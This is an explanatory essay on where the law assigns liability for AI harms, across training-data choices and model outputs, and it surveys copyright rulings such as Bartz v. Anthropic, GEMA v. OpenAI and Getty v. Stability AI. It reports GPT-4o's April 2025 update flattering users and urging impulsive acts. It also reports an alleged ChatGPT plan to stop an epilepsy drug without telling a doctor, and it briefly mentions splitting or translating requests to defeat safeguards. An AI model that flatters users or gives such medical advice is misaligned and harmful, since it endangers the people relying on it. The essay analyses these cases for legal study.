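# Liability for what an AI model learned and for what it outputs

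## From training data to outputs, and where the law can assign responsibility

Liability is legal responsibility for harm, usually a duty to pay the person harmed. When the harm involves an AI model, such as a false accusation or dangerous medical advice from a chatbot, the law can hold a company responsible for giving a user the answer or for choosing, sometimes years earlier, what the model would learn from.

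In April 2025, the American company OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that its chatbot ChatGPT then used. The new version flattered users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. Before the release, OpenAI had begun using people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers in training. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so the ratings probably pushed the model towards agreement. OpenAI, which called this an early assessment, thought that several changes had each looked useful separately but had together weakened the training signal that kept flattery in check.

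A user who asked ChatGPT for advice that weekend could get a harmful answer, and someone at OpenAI had earlier chosen the data that made such an answer likely. Late on the Sunday, OpenAI changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation, which quickly softened the behaviour. On the Monday it began restoring the earlier model, which took about a day.

### The steps between data and answer

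A few parties appear in almost every dispute. The developer trains the model, the deployer offers it to users in a product, and the user makes the request. Often one company is both developer and deployer, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) adds the recipient, who is affected by the result but had no part in producing it. For example, a man would be a recipient if a chatbot called him a criminal in a conversation with a stranger.

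The developer starts by collecting data. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review backed by some 30 governments, describes developers and data workers gathering an immense number of examples from across the internet, then cleaning and sorting them. At this stage the developer can decline to copy pirated books, and can remove private records or material that would teach the model something dangerous, such as certain virology papers. Removing material so that the model does not learn it is called data filtering. Filtering is difficult because the collections are huge, filters make mistakes, and whether a text is harmful often depends on who is reading it and why.

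Most of the learning happens in the next step, pretraining. A model is a network of connections, and the computer stores the strength of each connection as a number called a weight. The training software shows the network some text, has it predict what comes next, and adjusts the weights when the prediction is wrong. This takes weeks or months, with billions or trillions of examples and tens of thousands of specialised chips or more. The weights come to store mostly general knowledge, such as grammar, facts and styles of writing. They also store some particular training data so strongly that the model can reproduce it, for instance a song lyric or somebody's phone number. This is called memorisation. Only the developer can change anything during pretraining, and redoing it is expensive because building a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

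A pretrained model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant, so developers train it further on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of material. This is called fine-tuning, and much of it relies on human preferences. OpenAI says it first trains the model on good answers written by people or by existing models. It then has the model write responses to a prompt, scores them, and adjusts the weights so that high-scoring kinds of response become more likely. The score combines several signals, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. How much each signal counts is a training choice, meaning a decision before release about data, objectives or fine-tuning that shapes what the model learns. In its first statement on the April update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

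The company that fine-tunes a model may not be the one that pretrained it. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes two firms that fine-tune OpenAI's models on their own legal data and sell the results to attorneys as legal assistants. Such a firm is a deployer and also a developer for the last stage of training.

Once training has produced a finished set of weights, the developer has to decide whether to release them. It can still test the model, retrain part of it, or hold it back. In April 2025, OpenAI's automated tests of a model update looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some of its expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but no test in the release process measured flattery specifically. OpenAI released the update and later called that the wrong decision.

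The developer also chooses how to release the weights. The developers of most of the best-known chatbots keep the weights private and let users send requests to the company's computers. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, alter and run outside the developer's control. As Bengio and colleagues explain, open weights let researchers and smaller companies study the model and adapt it cheaply. They also let anyone remove the model's safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies. If OpenAI had published the April weights for download, it could have offered a corrected version, but nobody would have had to install it.

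From here on, the deployer has most of the control. Many products add retrieval, which means they fetch documents when a user asks a question and build the answer from those documents rather than from what the model learned in training. A legal assistant, for example, might look up recent judgments. If a fetched document is false or out of date, the answer may be wrong even if the model's weights are fine. Fixing this can be as simple as removing the document or changing which sources the product searches.

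Deployers also write standing instructions, like those OpenAI changed on the Sunday night, and many install an output filter, which is software that checks requests or answers and blocks some of them. A filter can stop a recipe for a poison from reaching the user even if the model can write one. Bengio and colleagues rate such filters as very effective against accidents and misuse, though they require extra computing power and are vulnerable to some deliberate attacks. The knowledge stays in the weights, so the protection lasts only while the filter is running and nobody gets around it.

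The user's prompt comes last. The user decides what to ask, how much background to give and whether to act on the reply. Some users try to defeat the safeguards, for example by putting a forbidden request into a rare language or splitting it into innocent-looking pieces. Others trust the answer too much. Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'* describes a 60-year-old who consulted ChatGPT before changing his diet, bought sodium bromide online and arrived in an emergency department with paranoia and hallucinations after taking it for three months. His own actions came between the conversation and the poisoning. The output is what appears on the screen, or what the system does in the world if it can carry out tasks.

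Hardly anyone can see this whole chain. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) uses the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which a company cannot see, which is often its own contract partners. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of 122 studies on who is accountable for the outputs of language models, lists the evidence each party holds. The developer has its evaluation reports, a fine-tuning company has its own training records, and the application builder has logs of what the system retrieved. A person who wants to prove what went wrong may need records from all of them. The system may also have changed by then, because developers update models after release and deployers replace documents and instructions.

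### What the injured person has to prove

Compensation is money that puts the injured person, as far as money can, back where they would have been without the harm. For example, a driver who dents a parked car pays for the repair. Courts can sometimes also award punitive damages, which are meant to punish, or order a company to change what it does.

Being hurt is rarely enough to get compensation. Under negligence, a person or company is responsible for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. A supermarket that leaves spilled oil on the floor all morning will probably owe compensation to a customer who slips on it. If the oil had spilled ten seconds before the fall, it probably would not, because even a careful shop could not have mopped it up in time. In a negligence case over the April update, a court would examine OpenAI's decision to release it, including what its testers had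 said, what its tests left out, and whether a careful developer would have waited.

Strict liability is responsibility for harm without proof of carelessness. If a kettle leaves the factory with a hidden fault and shocks its buyer, the manufacturer has to pay even if it inspected every kettle carefully. The buyer must still show that the kettle was defective and that the defect caused the harm. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) points out that product liability can reach every party in the chain of commerce, and that the court then lets them sort out who finally pays. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that a revised European Union directive extends strict liability to the makers of defective software and components.

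Both kinds of liability require causation, the link between what the defendant did and the harm. Suppose a mechanic forgets to tighten a wheel, and on the way home another driver runs a red light and hits the car. The mechanic was careless, but the crash would have happened anyway, so the mechanic is not liable for it. Courts usually also ask whether the defendant could have foreseen this sort of harm, which is hard to answer when the defendant developed a model that people use for everything from writing poetry to asking about medication.

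On 27 October 2026 the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old woman with epilepsy, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco County Superior Court, a state trial court. According to EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026), they allege that in January GPT-4o gave her a plan to cut her daily dose of lamotrigine from 400 milligrams to zero over about 25 days, and advised her not to tell her doctor. She died in February. The claims include negligence and product liability, and no court had ruled on them when the report appeared. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* adds the allegation that ChatGPT was in effect practising medicine without a licence. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said that Wan had used an older version, no longer available.

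The parents have to connect the conversation to the reduced dose, and the reduced dose to the death. The complaint reports that the medical examiner found sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, with the drug in her blood far below the laboratory's stated range. However, the drug's official US label calls for withdrawal in stages over at least two weeks, and the alleged plan was longer than that, so its speed alone may not prove much. The alleged advice not to tell the doctor looks more damaging. The parents also say that OpenAI put engagement and user growth ahead of safeguards, which concerns decisions made before the conversation began. To blame a particular training choice, they would then have to connect that choice to the answer Wan received, and harms from AI are often hard to trace to specific design decisions.

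### Why the two moments come apart

A developer can obey every law in training and still release a model that gives harmful answers. Some errors arise even from good data. Chaturvedi and colleagues cite a mathematical result that a model whose confidence matches the statistics of its training data must state falsehoods at some minimum rate, which depends on the share of facts that appear in the data only once. A developer can also take training material unlawfully and end up with a model that never harms a user or repeats any of that material. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a federal trial court in California ruled in June 2025 on books that the AI company Anthropic had taken from pirate sources. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026) quotes the court as saying that Anthropic's later purchase of a copy "will not absolve it of liability for the theft". That wrong was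 complete before any user asked the model a question. The case later ended in a settlement.

The defendants can also differ. If a legal assistant invents a precedent, the fault might lie with the developer of the underlying model, with the firm that fine-tuned it, or in the database the assistant searched. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* argues that once another company has adapted a model, nobody can cleanly separate the system into its original parts to determine who is responsible for which behaviour. The companies can agree by contract how to split any losses, but as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) observes, such contracts do not allocate losses to or from the person harmed, who usually never signed one.

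The law could assign responsibility in three ways. It could hold a company liable only for what its system produces, however it trained the model. It could hold a developer liable only for its choice of training data and methods, whatever the model later produces. Or it could do both, so that an unlawful or careless training choice and a harmful output can each create liability, for the same company or different ones.

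## Bartz v. Anthropic: copying books for training judged separately from outputs

Copyright law gives a book's copyright owner control over who may copy it. A developer copies books when it assembles training data, and its model may copy them again when it answers a user, so the owner can sue over either. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, count more than a hundred pending lawsuits alleging that generative AI infringes copyright. Most challenge training, and a growing number challenge outputs.

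### Fair use

In the United States, a developer's main defence is fair use, a rule that permits some copying without the owner's consent. For example, it may permit a newspaper critic to copy two paragraphs of a novel into a review. Under the Copyright Act, a federal statute, judges must consider four factors when deciding whether copying is fair use.

The first factor is the purpose and character of the use. The critic uses the text for a different purpose from the novelist's. Judges call such a use transformative, and this favours the critic even though the newspaper makes money. The second is the nature of the work. A novel gets stronger protection than a factual text, which counts slightly against the critic. The third is the amount copied, and two paragraphs are no more than a review needs. The fourth is the effect on the market for the original. Nobody will read the review instead of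 the novel, so this factor also favours the critic. A judge weighs the four together, without a formula, and whoever did the copying has to prove that it was fair.

When a company uses the same work in several ways, the judge has to assess each use separately. In a 1992 case about the oil company Texaco, a federal trial judge in New York distinguished the journals Texaco had paid for and kept in its library from the photocopies its employees made for their own desks. He ruled that the photocopies infringed copyright. He thought copies for use in the laboratory might have been fair use, but employees rarely made any. An appeals court upheld the ruling in 1994.

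### What Anthropic did with the books

Authors Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, in August 2024. Judge William Alsup of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the federal trial court in San Francisco, issued the *Order on Fair Use* on 23 June 2025. The order was a summary judgment, a ruling without a trial on facts that the parties do not genuinely dispute. Where the evidence could support either side, Alsup accepted the authors' version.

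Early in 2021 one of Anthropic's founders downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 books that he knew to be unauthorised copies. That June he downloaded at least five million more copies from the pirate site Library Genesis, and in July 2022 the company downloaded at least two million from another, the Pirate Library Mirror. In 2024 Anthropic hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project. Turvey wrote to major publishers about licences but let the conversations lapse. His team then bought millions of printed books, many of them second-hand, and contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. Anthropic put the scans and the pirated files into a central library that it meant to keep for ever, from which its engineers picked books for training.

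Alsup applied the four factors to each act:

| Act | Purpose | Nature of the work | Amount copied | Market effect | Fair use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying books to train models | For Anthropic | Against | For | For | Yes |
| Scanning purchased books | Strongly for | Slightly against | For | Neutral | Yes |
| Building a library of pirated books | Against | Against | Against | Against | No |

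Alsup compared training the model to a person reading to learn to write. An author can charge for a copy of a book, but not each time a reader remembers it or draws on it. He accepted that Anthropic could have trained its models without these authors' books, but the copying only had to be reasonably necessary, and training takes billions of words. The authors also said they were losing fees for licensing their books as training data. Alsup assumed such a market could develop but held that the Copyright Act did not entitle them to it.

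The scanning was easier to excuse. One digital copy replaced one paper copy, and nobody outside the company received it.

Anthropic argued that it could also keep the pirated files, because it had taken them to train models and training was fair use. Alsup disagreed and treated the library as a separate use, because Anthropic had not used every pirated book for training and had kept books even after deciding never to train on them again. He doubted that a developer could justify pirating a book it could have bought, even if it trained on the file immediately and then deleted it, but he did not need to decide that. His finding on training made no exception for copies made from pirated files. Anthropic could therefore be liable for how it had obtained and kept the books, and Alsup ordered a trial on that.

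### How the absence of infringing outputs helped Anthropic

The authors argued that the finished models had memorised their books almost word for word. Alsup assumed that this was true, but it did not change the result. Anthropic filtered the model's outputs before they reached users, and the authors did not allege that Claude had ever given anyone an infringing copy. Alsup wrote that infringing outputs would make "a different case", which the authors remained free to bring. He could therefore rule on training without comparing Claude's outputs with the books.

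Outputs still affected Alsup's reasoning on three of the four fair use factors. On the purpose of the use, he compared Anthropic's filters to the limits Google Books places on how much of a book one person can see, which keep people from using the search tool to read the book for free. On the amount copied, he held that how much of the work reaches the public matters most, and here none did. On market effect, he relied on the authors' concession that users had received no copies or close imitations. Although the filters operated after training, they made the training easier to defend. If Claude had recited whole chapters, Alsup might have reached a different result on the same training copies.

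### The $1.5 billion settlement

The trial on the pirated books never took place because the parties settled in August 2025. Anthropic had strong reasons to avoid a jury. US law lets a copyright owner claim damages without proving any loss, from $750 per work up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. For the 482,000 or so books in the settlement, damages would have been between about $360 million and $72 billion.

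Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book, to settle the case. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over when Alsup retired, gave the settlement final approval on 20 July 2026. By then authors or publishers had claimed about 91% of the books, according to the Associated Press's *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026) calls it the largest known settlement of a US copyright case. TechSpot's *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval* (2026) reports that the judge rejected objections that the payout was too small or that the lawyers were getting too much.

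The settlement covers far fewer books than the seven million files Anthropic downloaded. Many files were duplicates, and it includes only books from Library Genesis and the Pirate Library Mirror that their copyright owners had registered with the US Copyright Office in time.

Anthropic also agreed to destroy the files it had downloaded from those two sites, but did not have to withdraw any model. In return, the authors gave up claims about what Anthropic had already done with the listed books. Hogan Lovells' *Bartz et al. v. Anthropic PBC*, a law firm's case summary, describes the settlement as resolving past liability for pirated works only. The authors kept any claims about outputs, so a novelist whose text Claude reproduced could still sue. Because the case settled, no appeals court reviewed Alsup's ruling on fair use, and other judges are free to disagree with it.

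### Kadrey v. Meta: outputs that compete without copying

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a group of authors sued Meta for training its Llama models on their work. Within two days of Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same trial court also ruled for the developer, but he thought Alsup had paid too little attention to how a trained model affects the market for books. Clifford Chance's *AI and copyright*, a law firm's survey of the cases, quotes Chhabria's ruling at length.

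Chhabria called two of the authors' arguments "clear losers". The first was that Llama could reproduce snippets of their books. Meta had given its models extra training to stop them from reciting copyrighted text, and its expert, using prompts designed to extract such text, could get no more than 50 words and punctuation marks from the authors' books. Because Llama is an open-weight model, anyone running it privately could have left out a filter like Anthropic's, but Meta's extra training changed the weights themselves. The second argument was that the authors had lost licence fees for training data, which Alsup had also rejected.

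Chhabria thought an argument based on market dilution might succeed. People could use a model to generate thousands of romance novels that copy no sentences from existing books but together take readers away from the novelists whose work the model learned from. The plaintiffs in *Bartz* had raised a similar worry, and Alsup had answered that they might as well complain about teaching schoolchildren to write well, since that also produces competing books. Chhabria found the comparison inapt because a model, unlike a class of schoolchildren, lets one person produce countless competing works in a tiny fraction of the usual time.

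In Chhabria's view, training can be unlawful because of the outputs that follow, even if none of them infringes copyright. An output filter would not protect the developer, because a wholly new romance novel contains no copied passage to block. Meta won because the authors had barely raised the argument and offered no evidence that Llama was diluting the market for their books. Authors with better evidence might win against another developer that trained the same way.

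Chhabria is right that scale matters, since the fourth factor is about how much harm the market suffers. It is less clear that copyright should protect an author against books that copy nothing. Clifford Chance reports detailed and highly sceptical commentary from academics, some of whom question whether the idea is constitutional. Developers would also find the theory hard to apply, because they have to decide what to train on before anyone knows what users will make with the model.

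Chhabria also differed from Alsup on piracy. He held that Meta's use of pirate libraries did not give the authors an automatic win. The piracy could have affected the fair use analysis, but the authors had submitted no relevant evidence. Both rulings are summary judgments by trial courts and do not bind other courts.

### Thomson Reuters v. ROSS: unlawful training behind lawful outputs

The start-up ROSS Intelligence built a search engine that answered lawyers' questions with passages from court judgments. Anyone in the United States may copy those judgments, so the search engine's outputs infringed no copyright, and the dispute was about training.

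ROSS wanted to compete with Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's legal research service. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, which are short summaries of the points of law in a judgment. A contractor wrote about 25,000 training memos for ROSS, each with a legal question and four to six passages from judgments, labeled from "great" to "irrelevant". The memo writers used thousands of headnotes to write the questions. Judge Stephanos Bibas, in the federal trial court in Delaware, found that no reasonable jury could deny the copying of 2,243 headnotes. In February 2025 he held that this copying was not fair use.

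The Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit upheld his ruling on 29 September 2026. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*, it was the first American appeals court to address whether AI training can be fair use. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, wrote for three judges that this was "no more than an ordinary copyright case". ROSS had used the headnotes for a purpose very close to Westlaw's. It advertised comparisons of the two services, and some law firms switched.

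ROSS replied that it had used the headnotes only to train its system and had never shown them to users. The court treated training as an intermediate step towards a competing product. It called the use "minimally transformative at best", as quoted in TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026). ROSS's harmless outputs did not excuse the use, because the product as a whole was meant to replace the source of its training data.

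Montgomery-Reeves also noted that ROSS's system was not generative, because it only returned existing passages. Alsup had relied on the same distinction in 2025, when the plaintiffs in *Bartz* cited Bibas's ruling in their case against Anthropic. In his view, ROSS had trained a tool for finding judgments to compete with another such tool, whereas Claude writes new text.

The distinction may not protect every generative model. A chatbot trained on Westlaw's headnotes and sold to lawyers to write headnotes would create new text but also compete directly with Westlaw. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect parties in generative AI cases to test the ruling's reach almost immediately. The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, sees the ruling as a threat to generative AI developers, as shown by the title of its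 *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026). Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the decision for damaging fair use and objects that the judges misapplied merger, the rule that nobody can own the wording of an idea that people can express in only a few ways.

The appeal dealt with only the two questions that Bibas had sent to the appeals court before finishing the case, and the rest remains with the trial court. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026) concludes that as of 5 November 2026 American courts had still not settled whether AI companies may train on copyrighted work.

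### Why unlicensed training does not make every output an infringement

In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, the novelist Paul Tremblay and other authors argued that because OpenAI had trained on their books without permission, every answer from ChatGPT was an infringing derivative work. A derivative work is a new work based on an older one, such as a translation or a film of a novel, and only the copyright owner may authorise it.

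Martínez-Olguín, the judge who later approved the Anthropic settlement, dismissed this claim in February 2024 because the authors had not identified any output that resembled their books. To show that an output infringes, an author has to compare it with a particular work and identify protected expression copied from that work. Without that requirement, even a recipe from ChatGPT would infringe Tremblay's novels and every other copyrighted book in the training data. The ruling came early in the lawsuit and was not final, and the authors' claim about the training itself went ahead.

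Lemley and Cooper note that courts have also generally rejected the claim that a model is a derivative work simply because a developer trained it on somebody's book. Whether the model's weights contain a copy of the book is a separate question. Lemley has represented defendants in several of these cases, including *Kadrey* and *Bartz*.

Claims about specific outputs have got further. In two 2025 rulings, the federal trial court in Manhattan refused to dismiss claims by plaintiffs including the *New York Times* that outputs from OpenAI's models were substantially similar to their works. The plaintiffs still have to prove these claims. That can be difficult when the training data holds billions of works, because an output that resembles one article may draw as much on a hundred others about the same subject. Clifford Chance expects the link between an output and a particular work to be easier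 to prove when the subject appears in only one document, or very few, in the training data.

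## GEMA v. OpenAI and Getty v. Stability AI: whether a model contains what it learned

Developers copy works to train a model, and users may receive copies in its answers. If the model's weights also contain a copy of a novel, any company that stores the model also stores the novel, even if no user ever asks for it. Lemley and Cooper write that courts paid little attention to this possibility until November 2025, when courts in London and Munich ruled on it a week apart and reached opposite results. American courts have not yet faced the question.

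### How weights can hold a text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one of the likely tokens, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again.

The chance that a model will produce a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Suppose a user types "Twinkle, twinkle" and the model gives the next five words, "little star, how I wonder", probabilities of 0.98, 0.99, 0.95, 0.97 and 0.99. Their product is about 0.89, so the model will produce them in roughly nine attempts out of ten.

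Longer passages are far harder to reproduce. If a model gives each correct token a probability of 0.5, its chance of producing fifty in a row is about one in a quadrillion. For an even chance of producing all fifty, it has to average about 0.986 per token. A model that assigns such high probabilities to fifty tokens of distinctive prose has almost certainly memorised them.

Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models*, made this calculation for whole books. They gave a model fifty tokens from a book and calculated its chance of continuing with exactly the next fifty. With Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, the passages that had at least an even chance of being reproduced covered 42% of the first Harry Potter novel. For *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, who sued Meta, the figure was 0.13%. The most likely reason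 for such differences is repetition, since fans and websites often quote famous books and each quotation can end up in the training data. Because the answer varies from book to book, it makes little sense to ask whether a model contains its training data as a whole.

### Munich: nine songs in the weights

GEMA collects licence fees for songwriters, composers and music publishers in Germany. It sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine German songs, including the pop hit "Atemlos" and the children's Christmas song "In der Weihnachtsbäckerei". Munich Regional Court I (LG München I), a trial court, decided the case on 11 November 2025. Its judgment, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), concerns GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Nobody disputed that OpenAI had trained both models on the lyrics.

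GEMA's lawyers had asked ChatGPT simple questions, such as what the words of a song were or how its chorus went. For GPT-4o, they used customised versions of the chatbot that they told to act as an expert on song lyrics. They switched off web search, so ChatGPT could not have retrieved the lyrics online. It returned lyrics that were clearly recognisable, despite some changes.

OpenAI objected that GEMA had provoked these answers. To show how a user can do that, its lawyers wrote a prompt of thirteen small puzzles, such as six times six, whose answers together formed lines from two of the songs. The judges thought this example helped GEMA, because the lawyers had to lead the model to the lines almost word by word, whereas GEMA had only named a song. The judges also ruled out coincidence because the lyrics were too long and complex.

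OpenAI also argued that its models store only patterns learned from the training data as a whole, and that nobody can point to a part of the model that is the song. The court held that no such part has to be identified. In German law, a copy is any physical fixing of a work that people can perceive, with the help of a device if necessary. An MP3 file counts as a copy even though it discards much of the original recording. The judges also compared the weights to image files that scatter a picture's information across the file. They found it sufficient that the lyrics were reproducibly in the model, and left open how memorisation works in detail.

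The court then considered an exception in EU copyright law for text and data mining, which means using computers to find patterns, trends and correlations in works. Anyone with lawful access to a work may copy it for this purpose without paying, unless the copyright owner has opted out. The judges accepted that the exception applies to AI training, which they split into preparing the data, training the model and using it. They found that it covers copies made in preparing the data, because those copies serve only the later analysis and do not harm the songwriter's market. They found that it does not cover lyrics that remain in the weights after training, because those copies no longer serve to prepare for the analysis. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* (Meese, 2025) reports that the judges found this so clear that they saw no need to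 consult the EU's highest court.

GEMA had not sued over the copies OpenAI made while preparing its data. A developer in Germany may therefore be free to collect a song for training and still be liable if the model memorises it. CMS's *GEMA vs. OpenAI*, a law firm's summary, contrasts the case with one in Hamburg about copying done before training, to build a dataset. Alsup had taken almost the opposite view in *Bartz*, where memorisation alone did not make the training unlawful.

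The lyrics in ChatGPT's answers were further infringements. OpenAI was liable for them because, in the court's view, it controlled what the chatbot produced. A user can take over that control by provoking an output, but not by asking a simple question. In its press release, the court added that OpenAI had chosen the lyrics as training data and was responsible for the models' design and for what they had memorised.

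The court ordered OpenAI to stop copying the nine lyrics in its models and outputs, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. OpenAI must also disclose its revenue from the infringements and pay damages, though the amount is still undecided. GEMA lost only its claim that attributing garbled lyrics to the songwriters violated their personal rights.

### London: a model that stored no photographs

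Getty Images licenses photographs to newspapers, advertisers and other customers. It sued Stability AI, the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion, for taking millions of its pictures from the web to train the model. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith heard the trial in the High Court of Justice in June 2025 and gave judgment on 4 November (*Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited*, 2025).

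By then Getty had dropped most of its copyright case. It dropped the training claim shortly before closing arguments because it had no evidence that Stability had trained the model in the United Kingdom, and British copyright law does not cover copying done abroad. It also dropped its copyright claim about outputs, because Stability had blocked the prompts that Getty had used to produce its examples. Smith therefore never decided whether training on Getty's photographs was lawful.

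Getty still argued that importing the model into the UK was illegal. British law forbids a business to import or distribute an article that it knows, or has reason to believe, is an "infringing copy". The term includes an article made abroad if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty accepted that Stable Diffusion's weights contained none of its photographs, but argued that they were an infringing copy because training the model in the UK would have infringed its copyright.

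Smith rejected Stability's argument that an article must be a physical object. When Parliament passed the law in 1988, people kept electronic copies on floppy disks and tape, and now they keep them in the cloud, so an electronic copy in the cloud can be an article too. But it still has to be a copy. In a 2004 case about Sony, another judge had held that a memory chip was an infringing copy only for the fraction of a second in which it held copyrighted data. Stable Diffusion had never held any of Getty's photographs. Engadget's *UK High Court sides with Stability AI over Getty in copyright case* quotes Smith's conclusion that a model which "does not store or reproduce any copyright works" is not an infringing copy.

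The Munich and London rulings conflict less than their results suggest. GEMA had transcripts of ChatGPT reproducing its song lyrics. Getty conceded that the model stored no copies, and Smith found no evidence that it had memorised any of Getty's works. But she accepted expert evidence that image generators can memorise a picture, usually because it appears many times in the training data. A photographer who got a recognisable picture out of a model could bring a claim that Smith did not decide, and her view of cloud storage would help the photographer.

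Getty argued unsuccessfully that developers could be liable solely because of how they trained a model. On that argument, a model trained abroad on unlicensed pictures would infringe when a business brought it into Britain, even if it had memorised nothing. Accepting the argument would have closed a gap that lets developers train in whichever country has the most permissive law and sell the model everywhere else. It would also have stretched the word "copy" a long way, and Smith was probably right to leave that to Parliament.

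### Why both developers were liable for outputs

Getty won part of its trade mark claim. Its website puts a watermark on every picture that a visitor has not paid for, and Stable Diffusion had learned to imitate it, so some generated images carried a version of Getty's marks. Smith held that this infringed the trade marks in limited circumstances, where customers might be confused. She held Stability liable even though a user had written the prompt because, according to Mondaq's *Getty Image Loses Copyright Infringement Claim Against Stability AI*, Stability had ultimate control over the training datasets.

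The London and Munich courts both held the company that had decided what the model would learn responsible for an infringing output, and neither let the company blame a user who had made an ordinary request. In London, Smith reached this result without finding that the training itself broke any law. A training choice can therefore determine who is liable for an output even where nobody can sue over the training. However, the London finding is limited to trade marks, and the outcome in Munich might have been different if GEMA had used something like OpenAI's thirteen puzzles.

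### Where the appeals stand

Neither copyright ruling is final. OpenAI appealed the GEMA ruling in early December 2025, according to the Swiss law firm MME (2026). The case went to the Munich Higher Regional Court, and Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026) still listed it as under appeal on 19 August 2026.

In London, Smith let Getty appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy" but refused Stability permission to appeal on the trade marks, according to Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings*. Tobitt (2025) quotes her saying the point had "potentially far-reaching ramifications" for AI models and for software in general. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* previewed the Court of Appeal hearing in 2026. Because Getty withdrew its training claim, the appeal cannot settle whether training in Britain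 on unlicensed work is lawful.

The EU's highest court may also affect the Munich appeal through its ruling in *Like Company v. Google*, a Hungarian case. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that an adviser to the court has suggested Google could be liable for infringing answers.

### GEMA v. Suno: the same court goes further

On 31 July 2026 the same Munich court ruled for GEMA against Suno, an American company whose software generates songs. The case concerned the music of six hits, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". Suno had bypassed a technical lock to copy the recordings from YouTube. The court again found that the models, stored on servers in Germany, contained the works, and that the data mining exception did not cover this. Separately, the exception did not apply because Suno had bypassed the lock and so never had lawful access to the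 recordings.

Suno blamed GEMA's prompts for the outputs, with more reason than OpenAI had. Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* reports that GEMA entered a song's title, its original lyrics and a musical style, then repeated the same prompt between four and 176 times. The judges still called the prompts simple because they included no melody, harmony or rhythm. They held Suno liable for the outputs because it had selected the training data and caused the memorisation. Morrison Foerster expects Suno to challenge this finding on appeal.

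The number of attempts matters less for proving memorisation than for judging how easily users get infringing songs. If a model produced a recognisable "Daddy Cool" in only one attempt out of a hundred, somebody who tried 176 times would have about an 83% chance of hearing it at least once, but hardly any ordinary user would try that often. A long melody that the prompt never mentioned is very unlikely to appear by luck even once in 176 attempts, so a single close match is good evidence that the model has stored the melody.

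The court also ruled on Suno's training in the United States. Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* (2026) explains that the court took jurisdiction under a German law that only collecting societies such as GEMA can use. The court then applied American fair use law and rejected Suno's defence, distinguishing *Bartz* and *Kadrey* because nobody had shown that the models in those cases gave users close copies. Suno's outputs therefore helped to make its training unlawful. The order in LG München I (2026) bars Suno from copying the works in the United States to train a music model. The ruling is not final and does not bind American courts, where a separate case against Suno is pending.

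### Does a model hold a copy only if the work is easy to extract?

Lemley and Cooper predict that American courts will treat a model as a copy of a work only if someone can extract the work from it without much difficulty. They do not much like this result as policy and suggest changes to the law, but they think it is the most likely reading of current law.

The test avoids the absurdity of calling a model a copy of every text that somebody can coax out of it. A patient user can make a model write almost anything, as OpenAI's lawyers did with their puzzles. The test also fits the US Copyright Act, which defines a copy partly by whether people can perceive the work from it, directly or with a machine. And an author can apply the test without seeing the training data or the weights, by asking the chatbot for the book. Outputs are then the evidence of what the model learned, even in a lawsuit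 about the model alone.

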